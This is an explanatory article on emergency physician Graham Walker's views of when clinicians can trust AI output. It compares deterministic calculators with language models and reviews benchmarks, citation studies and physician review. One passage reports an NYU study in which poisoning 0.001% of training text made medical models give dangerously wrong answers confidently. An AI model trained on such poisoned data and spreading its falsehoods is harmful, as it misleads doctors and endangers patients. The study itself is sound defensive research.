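# Graham Walker on when clinicians can trust AI output and how they should verify it

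## Who is Graham Walker, and why does he treat a calculator differently from a chatbot?

Graham Walker is an American emergency physician and clinical informaticist, a doctor who works on the software that other doctors use. In 2005 he built MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, and he is now its Head of AI. In interviews and essays he has argued that doctors can work with AI tools that make mistakes, as long as they can see what an answer is based on and how far to trust it. His argument relies on a comparison between calculators and chatbots. Calculators like MDCalc's are deterministic, which means they apply a fixed formula or rule, so the same inputs always give the same output. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and writes its answer piece by piece by predicting what comes next.

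Walker earned his medical degree at Stanford and trained in emergency medicine in Manhattan, according to Fierce Pharma Week's speaker biography, *Graham Walker, MD*. He then spent nearly two decades with The Permanente Medical Group, the doctors' group that serves the Kaiser Permanente health system in Northern California, where he treated emergency patients and helped lead the introduction of AI. In January 2025, on *AI vs. Doctors*, an episode of the podcast Dirty White Coat, he said he split his time about evenly between the two. He also co-founded Offcall, a company that aims to reduce physician burnout, and created the Physicians' Charter for Responsible AI, a set of ten rules published in August 2023.

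Walker created MDCalc as a tired trainee so that he wouldn't have to memorize risk scores. He met his co-founder, Joe Habboushe, during residency. In *A Letter From the Founders*, Walker and Habboushe (2025) report company figures of nearly 900 calculators and an audience of more than four in five US clinicians. Walker therefore has a commercial interest in how doctors judge AI. MDCalc's selling point is that doctors can see the evidence behind its tools, and it competes with chatbots for use at the bedside. In the same letter, he and Habboushe describe rival AI as "often untested or opaque" and announce AI-powered search on MDCalc. Their company gains if doctors decide that AI lacks trust and that MDCalc can supply it. Walker may still be right, but his comparison of calculators and chatbots needs testing against work by people outside the company.

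### How a decision rule works

Many of MDCalc's tools apply a clinical decision rule, which is a short set of criteria, derived from patient studies, that guides a medical decision. For example, the well-known Canadian CT Head Rule helps doctors decide which patients with a minor head injury can safely go without a CT scan.

To derive such a rule, researchers list features that might matter, often by asking experienced doctors. They record those features in a large group of patients, find out which patients had the dangerous condition, and use statistics to keep the few features that best separate them from the rest. For the head rule, researchers studied 3,121 patients and kept five high-risk items and two medium-risk ones, according to JournalFeed's summary, *Canadian CT Head Rule to Reduce CT Use* (2017).

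Researchers then validate the rule by testing it on patients other than those used to build it, because a rule nearly always performs best on the patients it came from. The emergency physician Justin Morgenstern (2023), in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, cites a San Francisco rule for patients who faint. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, was 96 to 98% in the early studies. Three outside teams got closer to 90%, and another got 74%. The head rule has done better. The teaching site Core EM lists external tests from 2005 and 2012, and MDCalc's *Canadian CT Head Injury/Trauma Rule* reports that validation studies have consistently found 100% sensitivity for injuries that need neurosurgery. Ideally, researchers then study whether doctors who use the rule treat patients any better, though few rules reach that stage.

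After all this, the computing is trivial. The software asks for each item and applies the same logic every time.

Habboushe, who is MDCalc's chief executive as well as an emergency physician, supplies a case that shows why this matters. It opens his essay *Fluent Isn't Correct*, which appeared on MDCalc's blog in late 2026. A 65-year-old man has slipped on ice, hit his head and briefly lost consciousness. The resident looking after him reports that he is negative on the Canadian CT Head Rule, and she wants to send him home without a scan. Here is her patient set against the rule as MDCalc computes it:

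| Item in the rule | The patient | Positive? |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow Coma Scale (a 15-point alertness score) below 15 two hours after injury | 15 | No |
| Suspected open or depressed skull fracture | No sign | No |
| Any sign of fracture at the base of the skull | No sign | No |
| Two or more episodes of vomiting | None | No |
| Age 65 or over | 65 | **Yes** |
| Amnesia for 30 minutes or more before the injury | No mention | – |
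| Dangerous mechanism, such as a fall from over 3 feet | Slipped on ice | No |

The resident is wrong because one high-risk item is positive, and MDCalc advises considering a CT scan in that case. She presumably remembered the cut-off as "over 65". That mistake is easy to make, since JournalFeed's summary gives the item as "age >65 years", and the same man would pass under that wording. Her supervisor can catch the error without already knowing the answer, by going through the rule's seven yes-or-no items to find the one that fails. The rule's text is public, so anyone can check a faulty copy against it.

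### How a language model arrives at an answer

An LLM asked about the same patient instead breaks the text so far into small units, calculates how probable each possible next unit is, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Unless its developers have connected it to a search engine or a calculator, it never looks up the head rule during this process. It has only statistical traces of the many descriptions of the rule in its training text, which may well include both "≥65" and ">65". The choice of each unit usually involves some chance, so the answer can also change from one attempt to the next. In January 2026, R&D World described a study in which older models gave contradictory advice up to 40% of the time across repeated sessions.

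Generative models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. Mel Herbert, who hosted the January 2025 podcast, asked Walker whether newer models were getting better at avoiding this or whether the problem was intrinsic to the technology. Walker said both were true. The models are "just trying to predict the best next word", and a likely next word is not always a true one. Herbert gave the example of a colleague who asked an LLM for a good muscle relaxant in pregnancy and got rocuronium. Rocuronium does relax muscles, but anesthetists use it to paralyze patients before putting in a breathing tube, and a pregnant woman who took it for back pain would stop breathing.

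Walker nonetheless found hallucinations less and less often, including fewer invented journal articles, even when he tried to provoke them. One reason, he said, was that developers had begun to feed a model's draft back to it and ask whether it seemed correct before showing it to the user. He compared the result to Wikipedia, where someone could have edited a page that morning to put the appendix on the wrong side of the body, but probably hadn't. His advice was to "consider but verify". These were one doctor's impressions of models that have since been replaced, and he said that nobody could yet quantify their accuracy.

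In that interview, he also distinguished generative from predictive AI. Predictive AI takes data about a patient and returns a number or a category, such as a risk of death within 30 days. Researchers can validate it much as they validate a decision rule, by comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients. Walker said MDCalc was then developing generative tools to help doctors find the right score, but not to build new scores, because generative AI "is really not going to be good at that". So he does not object to AI as such. The show notes to a webinar he gave that June, Offcall's *We're Sharing AI Secrets for Clinicians* (2025), list "Generative vs. Deterministic" among its topics. A guest essay by Vamsi Varra on MDCalc's blog in October 2026 divides the field in three because rules, regressions and language models fail in different ways.

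By August 2026, Walker was putting less weight on how often generative AI is wrong and more on how its errors look. In *Medicine Was Never Clean*, Walker wrote that generative AI "fails differently" because its fluent prose hides the doubt that a borderline lab result shows.

### How well do LLMs calculate?

The team at Walker's company, MDCalc, wrote in November 2026 that a language model can make serious mistakes on tasks that clinicians think of as simple, such as calculating a risk score. They made the claim while announcing a podcast with the medical-reference company AMBOSS. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2024, and the results have changed a good deal.

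The usual test is *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), by Nikhil Khandekar and colleagues. It covers 55 calculators. For each question, the model reads a patient note, picks out the values it needs, recalls the formula and works out the result. Point scores must be exactly right, and equation results must be within 5%. GPT-4, given one worked example, answered about 51% of the questions correctly. Khandekar and colleagues concluded that no model they tested was reliable enough for clinical use.

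Alex Goodell and colleagues then tested ways to improve language models' clinical calculations in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (2025). They first gave ChatGPT 48 calculation tasks, and it got a third of its attempts wrong. In 10,000 further trials, they gave models one of three aids: retrieved reference text, a code interpreter for running programs, or a set of purpose-built calculators. The calculators helped most, cutting wrong answers from 88% to 16% for models based on LLaMA and from 64% to 4.8% for those based on GPT.

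In a March 2026 audit of the benchmark, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) pointed out that no doctor memorizes these formulas either, and tried putting the calculator's specification in the prompt. On the full set of 1,100 questions, a mid-range model called GLM-4.6V went from 51.9% to 81.5%. (It could run code in both conditions, so the starting figure may overstate its unaided ability.) Krohn-Grimberghe then gave the 198 questions that the model still missed under the best version of the prompt to a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, which also had search and tools. It solved 140. If GPT-5.2 would also have solved everything the weaker model did, its accuracy on the full set would be 94.7%, or 97.4% after allowing for ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys. These are estimates of a ceiling, because nobody ran GPT-5.2 on the whole set.

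The audit also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators, which are ordinary deterministic code. Because a variable name was misspelled "liver_diease", an index of chronic illness never gave patients points for liver disease. A pneumonia score used a blood-urea threshold of 19 instead of 20, the same kind of mistake the resident made. Deterministic code repeats an error like this every time the same case is entered. Language models also helped produce the answer key, according to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), the physician-supervised audit.

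Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.3% on the benchmark in January 2026, R&D World reported. The following month, Anthropic reported 86.24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote and ran code to do the arithmetic. The later test used corrected answers, which account for some of the increase. Even so, "LLMs can't do the math" is out of date as a general objection, at least for models that can run code. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 points of the original difficulty to recalling formulas and most of the rest to arithmetic. Only three to five points came from misreading the patient's note, and reading the note is the part of the task most like a doctor's work.

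### Does a chatbot with a calculator remove the difference?

If the errors come from recall and arithmetic, the obvious fix is to have the LLM read the note and a validated calculator do the computing. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research*, recommends this approach. In January 2025, Walker said MDCalc was building something close to it.

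Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test so far in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*. They had GPT-5.5 write a small program for each of the 55 calculators, using rules it retrieved from sites such as MDCalc. A much smaller model then read each note and filled in the inputs, and the program computed the answer. The combination got 86.73% of the 1,100 test cases right. The small model alone, trained for the task but with no calculator, got 69.46% right.

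The errors in the other 146 cases bear on Walker's distinction. In 66 of them, the inputs were correct, but either the program was faulty or its output broke the benchmark's rules on rounding, dates or format. One program looked for the word "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found it inside the longer word, and converted a steroid dose to 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. An LLM had written that code, and Zhong and colleagues had checked each program on only eight examples. A calculator that clinicians had reviewed by hand should do better.

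A perfect calculator would not have prevented the other 80 errors. In one case, the patient had chest pain and was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The model didn't infer that he had high cholesterol, so it counted two risk factors instead of three. As a result, his HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious cardiac event, came out at 4 instead of 5. The error was harmless because both scores fall in the middle band, but a score of 3 instead of 4 would have moved a patient into the low-risk group, whom doctors often send home. With flawless calculators, the system could have reached about 93% accuracy, and the remaining wrong answers would all have come from correct formulas.

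Choosing the calculator is harder still. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 118 scenarios worded as a busy doctor might word them, without naming any calculator. The models had to query a patient database, decide which scores applied and compute them. Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer, chose about 67% of the right calculators and got 34% of the results right. The models could look up the rules and run code, but mostly didn't. GPT-5, for example, ran code about once in every 17 tasks. Newer models may well be better at this. Choosing is hard for people too, since a search for "pulmonary embolism" on MDCalc brings up 36 results.

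So a tool call makes the calculation deterministic, but the generative model still chooses the calculator and interprets the patient's information. Doctors also make mistakes at those steps, as Habboushe's resident did, and Zhong and colleagues did not have clinicians work through the same notes for comparison. If the screen lists the inputs, a doctor has a chance of noticing "high cholesterol: no" beside a prescription for atorvastatin. Showing only the total can make a guess about the patient look like a measurement.

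### Calculators can mislead too

Morgenstern made that complaint about ordinary calculators in 2023, using MDCalc as his example. He had used the RASP score, which estimates the risk of catching HIV from a needle injury, with many patients. While preparing a talk, he looked for the study behind it and found one paper that described the score without explaining where it came from. "As far as I can tell, the score was just made up," he wrote. MDCalc gave him a specific number with no confidence interval and no indication that it might be wrong. He objects to the "apparent objectivity and precision" of such tools, and Walker says something similar about fluent prose.

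Validation also doesn't settle whether a rule is worth using. Morgenstern cites a review of 131 studies of decision aids in which only 15 compared the aid with doctors' own judgement, and the aid did better in two of those. Even the Canadian CT Head Rule, which exists to reduce scanning, did not do so in a randomized trial. CT use rose from 63% to 76% of patients at six emergency departments that adopted the rule and from 68% to 74% at six comparison hospitals, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Morgenstern (2023), in *We should stop using the Canadian CT head rule*, argues that impressive sensitivity often brings patients no benefit. The trial is good evidence that the rule failed to cut scanning, but weaker evidence for his further view that it has made emergency medicine worse.

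This objection is awkward for Walker because it shows that a deterministic tool can also hide its weaknesses. He can fairly reply that the RASP score's weakness was discoverable. The score is fixed and its citation is public, so one doctor with some spare time could trace the citation and find no support for the score. A chatbot's answer may offer nothing similar to trace. But Morgenstern had already used the score on patients before he checked it, and few doctors will check during a shift.

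In December 2025, MDCalc (2025) announced a Quality Rating System that would evaluate more than 800 of its tools for clinicians and show a score on each tool's page. An outside advisory board helped set the criteria, which cover clinical need, scientific soundness and ease of use for doctors. A tool that studies have shown to worsen disparities gets no points for bias and fairness. The company promised the ratings for early 2026, but in May 2026 MDCalc's *Grading the Calculators* still said they would launch soon.

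A low rating beside a tool like the RASP score would answer much of Morgenstern's complaint. But MDCalc would be rating tools it publishes itself, and reducing the evidence to another precise-looking number. Its announced criteria do not include Morgenstern's minimum standard, that a rule should do better than a doctor's unaided judgement.

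## What must an AI answer show before a clinician relies on it?

In January 2025, Walker's answer was mostly about what the doctor should do. On Dirty White Coat, he advised doctors to "consider but verify", deliberately weakening "trust but verify" because nobody could yet say how often the models were right. He suggested treating a chatbot like a pretty good intern. Interns tend to want to do too much, so the attending, the senior doctor in charge, might listen to an intern's idea about sepsis and then decide against blood cultures.

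Walker compared AI output to a Wikipedia page on appendicitis, which is worth considering because it could be wrong today but probably isn't. Later in the same interview, he described a study that makes the comparison less comforting. A New York University team had just published *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data Poisoning Attacks* in Nature Medicine. They added documents containing deliberate medical falsehoods to the Pile, a huge collection of text used to train language models, and put medical questions to models trained on the result. By Walker's account, false documents making up 0.001% of the total were enough to produce dangerously wrong answers "with full confidence".

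Wikipedia keeps a history of every edit, so a reader who doubts the appendicitis page can see who changed it and undo the change. A chatbot's answer has no such history, so a doctor can't trace a false sentence to the document it came from. The experiment shows how little an attacker would need to plant, but it doesn't show that anyone has done this to a model that doctors use.

"Consider but verify" also leaves doctors to work out what to check and where. In two essays from August 2026, Walker addresses that gap and shifts much of the work from the doctor to the people who build the tool.

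### Noise that doctors can see

*Medicine Was Never Clean*, published on 7 August 2026, starts from the premise that medicine has always relied on unreliable information. Walker's examples are a borderline troponin (a blood test for heart damage), a chest X-ray that the radiologist calls "possible infiltrate", and an 81-year-old with nine other conditions whose risk score comes from a study of 43-year-old men. Doctors routinely filter this noise, he says, and can do so because they can see the doubt, which he calls legible uncertainty. But he argues that generative AI sounds like a senior attending whatever the quality of its evidence. It presents a large randomized trial in the same tone as a case series, which describes some patients with no comparison group. He concludes that the filter fails, because a doctor who would pause at a hedged imaging report gets no cue to pause at a confident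 hallucination.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, as one of Walker's own examples shows. A heart monitor displays "V Tach", a dangerous rhythm, while the patient, who has a tremor, sits reading a book. Nothing on the monitor indicates doubt, but the doctor catches the error because she can see the patient. The risk score's narrow study population is visible too, but only, as Walker concedes, "if you look". Doctors have therefore long worked with tools that give wrong outputs with no sign of doubt, and a second source of information has often protected them. A doctor who asks a chatbot about the medical literature usually has no second source to hand, which is why she asked, so the papers behind the answer have to serve as one. Walker's case for showing sources is therefore stronger than his case for showing doubt.

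Walker ends the essay with three questions to ask about every AI output: what it was based on, how strong that evidence is, and where it does not apply. Doctors already learn to ask the same questions about published studies.

### What the trust layer would contain

Eight days later, Walker's *The Trust Layer* set out five requirements for clinical AI, with a line or two on each. The right-hand column below describes what a developer would have to build to meet them.

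| Walker's requirement | What the tool would have to display or record |
|---|---|
| Evidence that a clinician can trace and grade | For each claim, the study behind it, with its design and size. For the tool itself, who tested it, against what standard and with what margin of error |
| Outputs that vary with the patient when they should, and otherwise don't | The patient details that the tool used, plus results from running the same case repeatedly and changing one detail at a time |
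| Legible uncertainty | A warning at the doubtful sentence, with the reason for the doubt |
| An accountability structure that people can follow | A log of each question, answer, source and software version, and a named team that receives error reports |
| Reasoning that a clinician can inspect | The steps from evidence to recommendation, so that a doctor who disagrees can find the step in dispute |

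The first requirement is credible evidence that the tool has been validated. Walker writes that colleagues have heard vendors call a tool "validated" and then found that its own developers wrote the study, or that the study covered 17 patients. A tool that made no mistakes in 17 patients could still have a true error rate as high as 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a large study needs to state what the tool is meant to detect. The Canadian CT Head Rule catches essentially every injury that needs neurosurgery, but *Computed Tomography After Minor Head Injury* gives its sensitivity for serious abnormal CT findings as 85%, against 99.4% for a rival rule. Much of the gap comes from simple skull fractures, which the Canadian rule was never meant to find.

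The accountability requirement is the largest addition to what Walker said in 2025. He wants someone to be able to answer "if this is wrong, who knows, and who fixes it?" Verifying an answer protects the doctor's own patient, and reporting an error to a team that can trace and correct it also protects other doctors' patients.

Reasoning that a clinician can inspect may be the hardest to provide, because a language model's explanation of itself is also generated text. When a reader of the medical newsletter Sensible Medicine asked OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors, how it chooses its sources, the reply described several stages of retrieval that favor recent and well-designed studies. That description may be accurate, but a doctor would need documentation or logs from the company to confirm it.

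### Does the sterile field support the argument?

Walker argues that developers should welcome these requirements because powerful medical technologies spread only once people trust them. His main example is surgery. Before the sterile field, he writes, operations "worked" but patients then died of infection. Antisepsis turned surgery from a "dangerous novelty" into routine care. He says AI's "capability stalls" without a trust layer.

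Surgery expanded before it was safe, and doctors were slow to adopt a safeguard even when there was good evidence for it. Surgeons began to operate under ether in 1846 and took on more operations as a result, but Joseph Lister did not publish his work on antisepsis until 1867. Ignaz Semmelweis had shown in the 1840s that handwashing cut deaths on a Vienna maternity ward, and many of his colleagues rejected the finding.

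Clinical AI is spreading in much the same way. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that two-thirds of US doctors were using OpenEvidence by October 2026. Walker allows for some early adoption but expects it to stall because institutions can't govern the tools. However, hospitals are adopting them too. Fierce Healthcare reported that NewYork-Presbyterian would deploy OpenEvidence across all its hospitals, and *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company began offering free systemwide deployments in December. Walker's prediction looks wrong so far. His analogy works better as a warning that patients are harmed when a technology spreads faster than its safeguards.

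Walker's requirements would make errors easier to see and trace, but none explicitly requires evidence that patients do better. Lister made his case for antisepsis with that kind of evidence, by showing that fewer of his patients died.

### Three questions about an ankle

In the January 2025 interview, Walker worried that a chatbot might suggest an infected joint to someone who couldn't recognize an ankle sprain, and that the patient would end up with a needle in the ankle. In an essay that MDCalc published on 2 October 2026, he describes missing a step on a hike outside Lisbon and showing his ankle to several AI tools. All of them advised an X-ray, but he decided against one. A doctor could receive the same advice with a citation to the Ottawa Ankle Rule, the standard decision rule for such injuries.

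The doctor could check the basis for the advice in under a minute by opening the rule. Under MDCalc's *Ottawa Ankle Rule*, a patient with ankle pain needs an X-ray if there is tenderness at the tip or along the back edge of either malleolus (the bony knobs on each side of the ankle), or if the patient couldn't take four steps both right after the injury and in the emergency department. Someone has to press on the bone and watch the patient try to walk. A photograph can't provide either result, so a tool that has only a photograph must be basing its advice on something else, such as the swelling, whatever it cites.

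A single grade for the evidence would hide how much the rule's reliability depends on its result and on how clinicians use it. *Evaluating the Patient with an Ankle or Foot Injury* describes a study of 670 children in which the rule caught every fracture. The rule's specificity, the share of people without a fracture whom it correctly clears, is only about 30 to 40%. A doctor can therefore rely on the rule when it clears a patient, but a positive result is weak evidence of a fracture. In a 1995 validation study, the rule missed 0.5% of fractures, and emDocs attributes most of those misses to clinicians misusing it.

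The validation studies in that review all took place in emergency departments, so a hillside in Portugal is outside the tested setting. The rule's exclusions can matter more than the setting. According to MDCalc, the Canadian CT Head Rule does not apply to children under 16, people on blood thinners or people who have had a seizure since the injury. An AI answer could get all seven items right for a man on a blood thinner and still be useless because the rule doesn't apply to him.

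After the three questions, the doctor knows what the rule requires and how good it is. She still doesn't know whether the tool applied the rule or only cited it, whether the tool missed a better study, or whether it would give the same advice tomorrow. The questions also don't cover whether an X-ray would change the treatment.

### Do cited sources make answers more accurate?

Companies that sell clinical chatbots make an argument close to Walker's. They say their answers are safer because the software searches guidelines and journals first, and the language model then writes from the results. In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health published a test of that claim in Nature Medicine, comparing OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Palmer (2026) reported in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*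 that the general models did better on all three sets of questions.

One set had 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. Google's Gemini got 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On 500 conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench, GPT scored 88.0% and the clinical tools just over 60%. The last set was 100 real questions from NYU doctors. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer without knowing which model had produced it (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*).

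OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, replied that the general models had already been trained on the public questions and answers. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, added that language models grade HealthBench and tend to "reward family resemblance". These are fair objections to the first two tests. Peer reviewers had also raised Nadler's objection, so the NYU team added the 100 unpublished questions. OpenEvidence objected to those too, because the team had not explained how it chose them and NYU was developing its own clinical model. The company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, but the researchers said they had disclosed their interests as the rules required. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that in September the company announced the first perfect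 score on MedQA, one of the benchmarks it had criticized.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that the 100 real questions were among its most compelling parts. She also thought the physicians' ratings would favor general models because those models are more fluent and conversational. If she is right, the fluency Walker warns about may have influenced even doctors whose only task was to judge the answers.

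Two other studies favored the clinical tools. In one, physicians rated OpenEvidence above three general models on accuracy, source quality and three other measures. But the company supplied the roughly 600 questions, helped design the data collection and paid the raters, which comes close to the kind of validation Walker complains about. The other study, by the research network ARISE, is more independent. On its NOHARM test, built from real requests for specialist advice, clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4% of cases and general models in 8.9 to 24.6%.

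The results differ partly because NYU's doctors asked short questions, while OpenEvidence's users asked much longer ones. Together, the studies don't show whether tools with citations are more or less accurate than tools without them. ARISE also found that the most common severe error was leaving out a critical recommendation. Opening every citation won't reveal an omission, and Walker's three questions don't cover omissions, so a doctor would also have to ask what is missing.

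### Real papers that may not support the claim

Fabricated citations are clearly less of a problem than they were. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 references it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three. General models have done much worse. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that about 7% of 2,736 orthopedic references were invented and only half were correct in every detail. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, which covered intensive care for brain injuries and strokes, more than a quarter of the references matched no real publication.

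A doctor can therefore expect an OpenEvidence citation to lead to a real paper. But Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the cited papers supported the claims, and Walker's first question depends on whether they do. A real citation for an unsupported claim may be more misleading than an invented one, because a quick search reveals an invented citation, but someone has to read the real paper to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

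An answer can also cite every paper accurately but draw on a skewed selection of them. Alex Knapp, a student at the University of Chicago, explains how in Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*. Standard retrieval ranks papers by how closely their wording and meaning match the question, regardless of quality or date. For years, doctors used stents to open blocked heart arteries in patients with stable chest pain. Then a trial called COURAGE challenged the practice. A tool searching soon afterwards would have found more papers in favor of stents than against, because the supporting papers had been accumulating for longer. Knapp advises doctors to check the dates of the citations and to be suspicious of an unhedged answer on a topic they know is contested.

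The user's location can also skew the selection. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries put standard questions about 10 common conditions to OpenEvidence. They rated about 88% of the results as completely or almost entirely accurate, but searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than those from elsewhere. The study was small, and the researchers did the rating themselves. Still, clinicians outside the United States have reason to check whose guidelines an answer is based on.

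In July 2026, OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, a feature that directly addresses Walker's second question. It gives each answer a letter grade based on factors such as study design and the strength of the results. OpenEvidence says the feature builds on GRADE, the framework that the World Health Organization and many guideline authors use. The company accurately describes it as "Grading the Evidence, Not the Answers", since an answer could cite an excellent trial, earn a high grade and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The grade itself also needs checking, because a language model assigns it.

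### Which kinds of stated doubt help?

Walker wants AI answers to show uncertainty as legibly as a good consult note, in which a specialist gives her best recommendation and admits that the case is "uncharted territory". A language model can easily produce such a warning, but it helps only if answers with the warning are wrong more often than answers without it. A developer can find that out only by tracking results.

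*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) draws on a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Giving participants the AI's overall accuracy, the most common approach in practice, did not improve their decisions. Showing them how the AI had done on similar earlier cases improved them, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. This supports Walker's view that doubt has to be visible where it applies, and it counts against a general disclaimer at the bottom of the screen. It also complicates his emphasis on showing the reasoning, since participants made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the system.

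To provide a signal like this, a clinical chatbot would need a large record of past answers marked right or wrong. PeerCheck, a system that OpenEvidence's competitor Doximity announced in December 2025, could supply part of that record. Specialists review a subset of AI answers for accuracy, strength of evidence and bias.

### Does checking cost more time than the tool saves?

Walker doesn't estimate how long verification takes. Lotan and colleagues' figures work out at about 33 references per answer, so a doctor who spent one minute on each abstract would need more than half an hour. If searching the literature herself would take ten minutes and reading the chatbot's answer takes one, she has nine minutes for checking before using the tool takes longer than searching. That is enough to look properly at perhaps three papers.

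Verifying every answer in full would therefore defeat the purpose of asking most questions. A doctor could reasonably open only the source for the claim that would change the treatment. That works well when the answer rests on one fact. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a research and education center, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, and asks a general model for a second opinion on tricky cases. A doctor can easily confirm a dose against a single reference, but a second opinion involves a chain of judgements that no one paper covers.

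Nadler says doctors solve this problem themselves by starting with questions whose answers they know and branching out as their trust grows. That gives them some experience of the tool's track record, much as Wang recommends. But they then move on to questions whose answers they don't know, where an error is, in Walker's words, "invisible unless you happen to already know the answer".

Software could take over some of the checking. *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*, in CAP Today, describes VeriFact, which uses language models to compare each statement in an AI-drafted note with the patient's own record. This is a narrower task than judging medical advice, because the software has a record to check against. According to Yesil (2026), in *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI*, MDCalc took on the broader task in November 2026 when it launched CrossCover, a checker for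 AI-generated clinical answers. Walker's company now has a product for the problem he describes in his essays, but CrossCover will save doctors time only if they can rely on it without checking its work too.

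## Can a physician's review catch the errors?

In January 2025, Walker's main safeguard was having the doctor review and sign the AI's output. On Dirty White Coat, he said he wanted AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note, to prepare orders too. He would tell a patient that he suspected appendicitis and wanted blood tests, a painkiller, 4 mg of an anti-nausea drug and a CT scan. The orders would be ready when he got back to his desk, and he would read them and click "sign", saving 10 or 20 clicks. "It's not doing something for me, it's teeing it up," he said. He called this low risk because it keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the output before it takes effect.

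The example is also low risk for a reason Walker didn't give. He has already decided what to order, so he can compare the screen with what he said a few minutes earlier. If the scribe writes 40 mg instead of 4 mg, he has a good chance of noticing. He is less likely to notice a missing order, especially late in a shift.

Walker also wants AI to offer its own ideas. He imagined "a little guardian angel on my shoulder" that would warn him if he was about to discharge someone without considering a particular diagnosis. He would choose which ideas to pursue, as he would with an intern's, and might decide not to look for mesenteric ischemia, for example, a loss of blood supply to the gut. An attending can supervise an intern this way because she usually knows more than the intern and can examine the patient herself.

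### Does the attending still know more than the intern?

Walker's evidence in 2025 came from a Swedish study, *ChatGPT (GPT-4) versus doctors on complex cases*, in which Arvidsson, Gunnarsson and colleagues had GPT-4 write free-text answers to cases from the family medicine specialist examination. Answers earned points for covering what mattered, such as the diet of a constipated four-year-old. By Walker's account, GPT-4 did worse than average family doctors and far worse than the best ones. He thought this kind of test was much closer to real practice than multiple-choice questions. But he also pointed out that the paper was almost a year old and the model had already been replaced, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

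He drew a broader lesson from it, that "it takes a doctor to get the content out of the human being patient". Someone has to know to ask whether chest pain is pleuritic (worse with breathing). The Swedish study couldn't test this, because GPT-4 worked from a written case and had no patient to question. *Clinical Performance and Communication Skills of ChatGPT Versus Physicians in Emergency Medicine* tested it with simulated patients. An emergency medicine professor scored ChatGPT significantly higher than the doctors for history-taking and empathy. Real patients are probably harder to interview. Herbert described the kind who complains of a sore ear and a bump, then mentions having had crushing chest pain the day before. Walker may still be right about patients like that, but he can no longer assume that only a doctor can take a good history.

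A study of real emergency patients went further. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, took 79 cases from a Boston hospital and asked OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians for possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's care. Other physicians, who didn't know which lists came from the AI, judged how often each list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

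| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

Science published a version with 76 patients in spring 2026, and headlines said that AI had beaten emergency doctors. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, objected in You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that both physicians were internists. She also argued that an emergency doctor's first job is to find whatever could kill the patient, so a good list may leave out the most likely diagnosis. And the model used information that the emergency team had already collected. Her objections refute the headlines, but they don't show that the attending has an advantage over the model. OpenAI released o1 a month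 before Walker's interview, and newer models are much stronger.

The same paper includes results that fit the intern comparison less well. On six unpublished diagnostic cases from an earlier study, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and doctors with conventional resources scored 74%. If doctors improved AI output the way an attending improves an intern's work, the doctors with GPT-4 should have scored higher than GPT-4 alone. Six cases is a small sample, and the doctors were using the chatbot as they pleased rather than reviewing a finished answer. Still, AI may now diagnose written cases better than the physician reviewing its work, whose remaining advantage is that she can examine the patient.

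### The X-ray that every tool recommended

Walker worried in 2025 that AI would lead to too much testing. He said doctors are right most of the time, so a tool that keeps suggesting other possibilities could mostly create work, cost and waste. Herbert added that a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, is possible in nearly any patient, and that lawyers might find the AI's suggestion in the chart.

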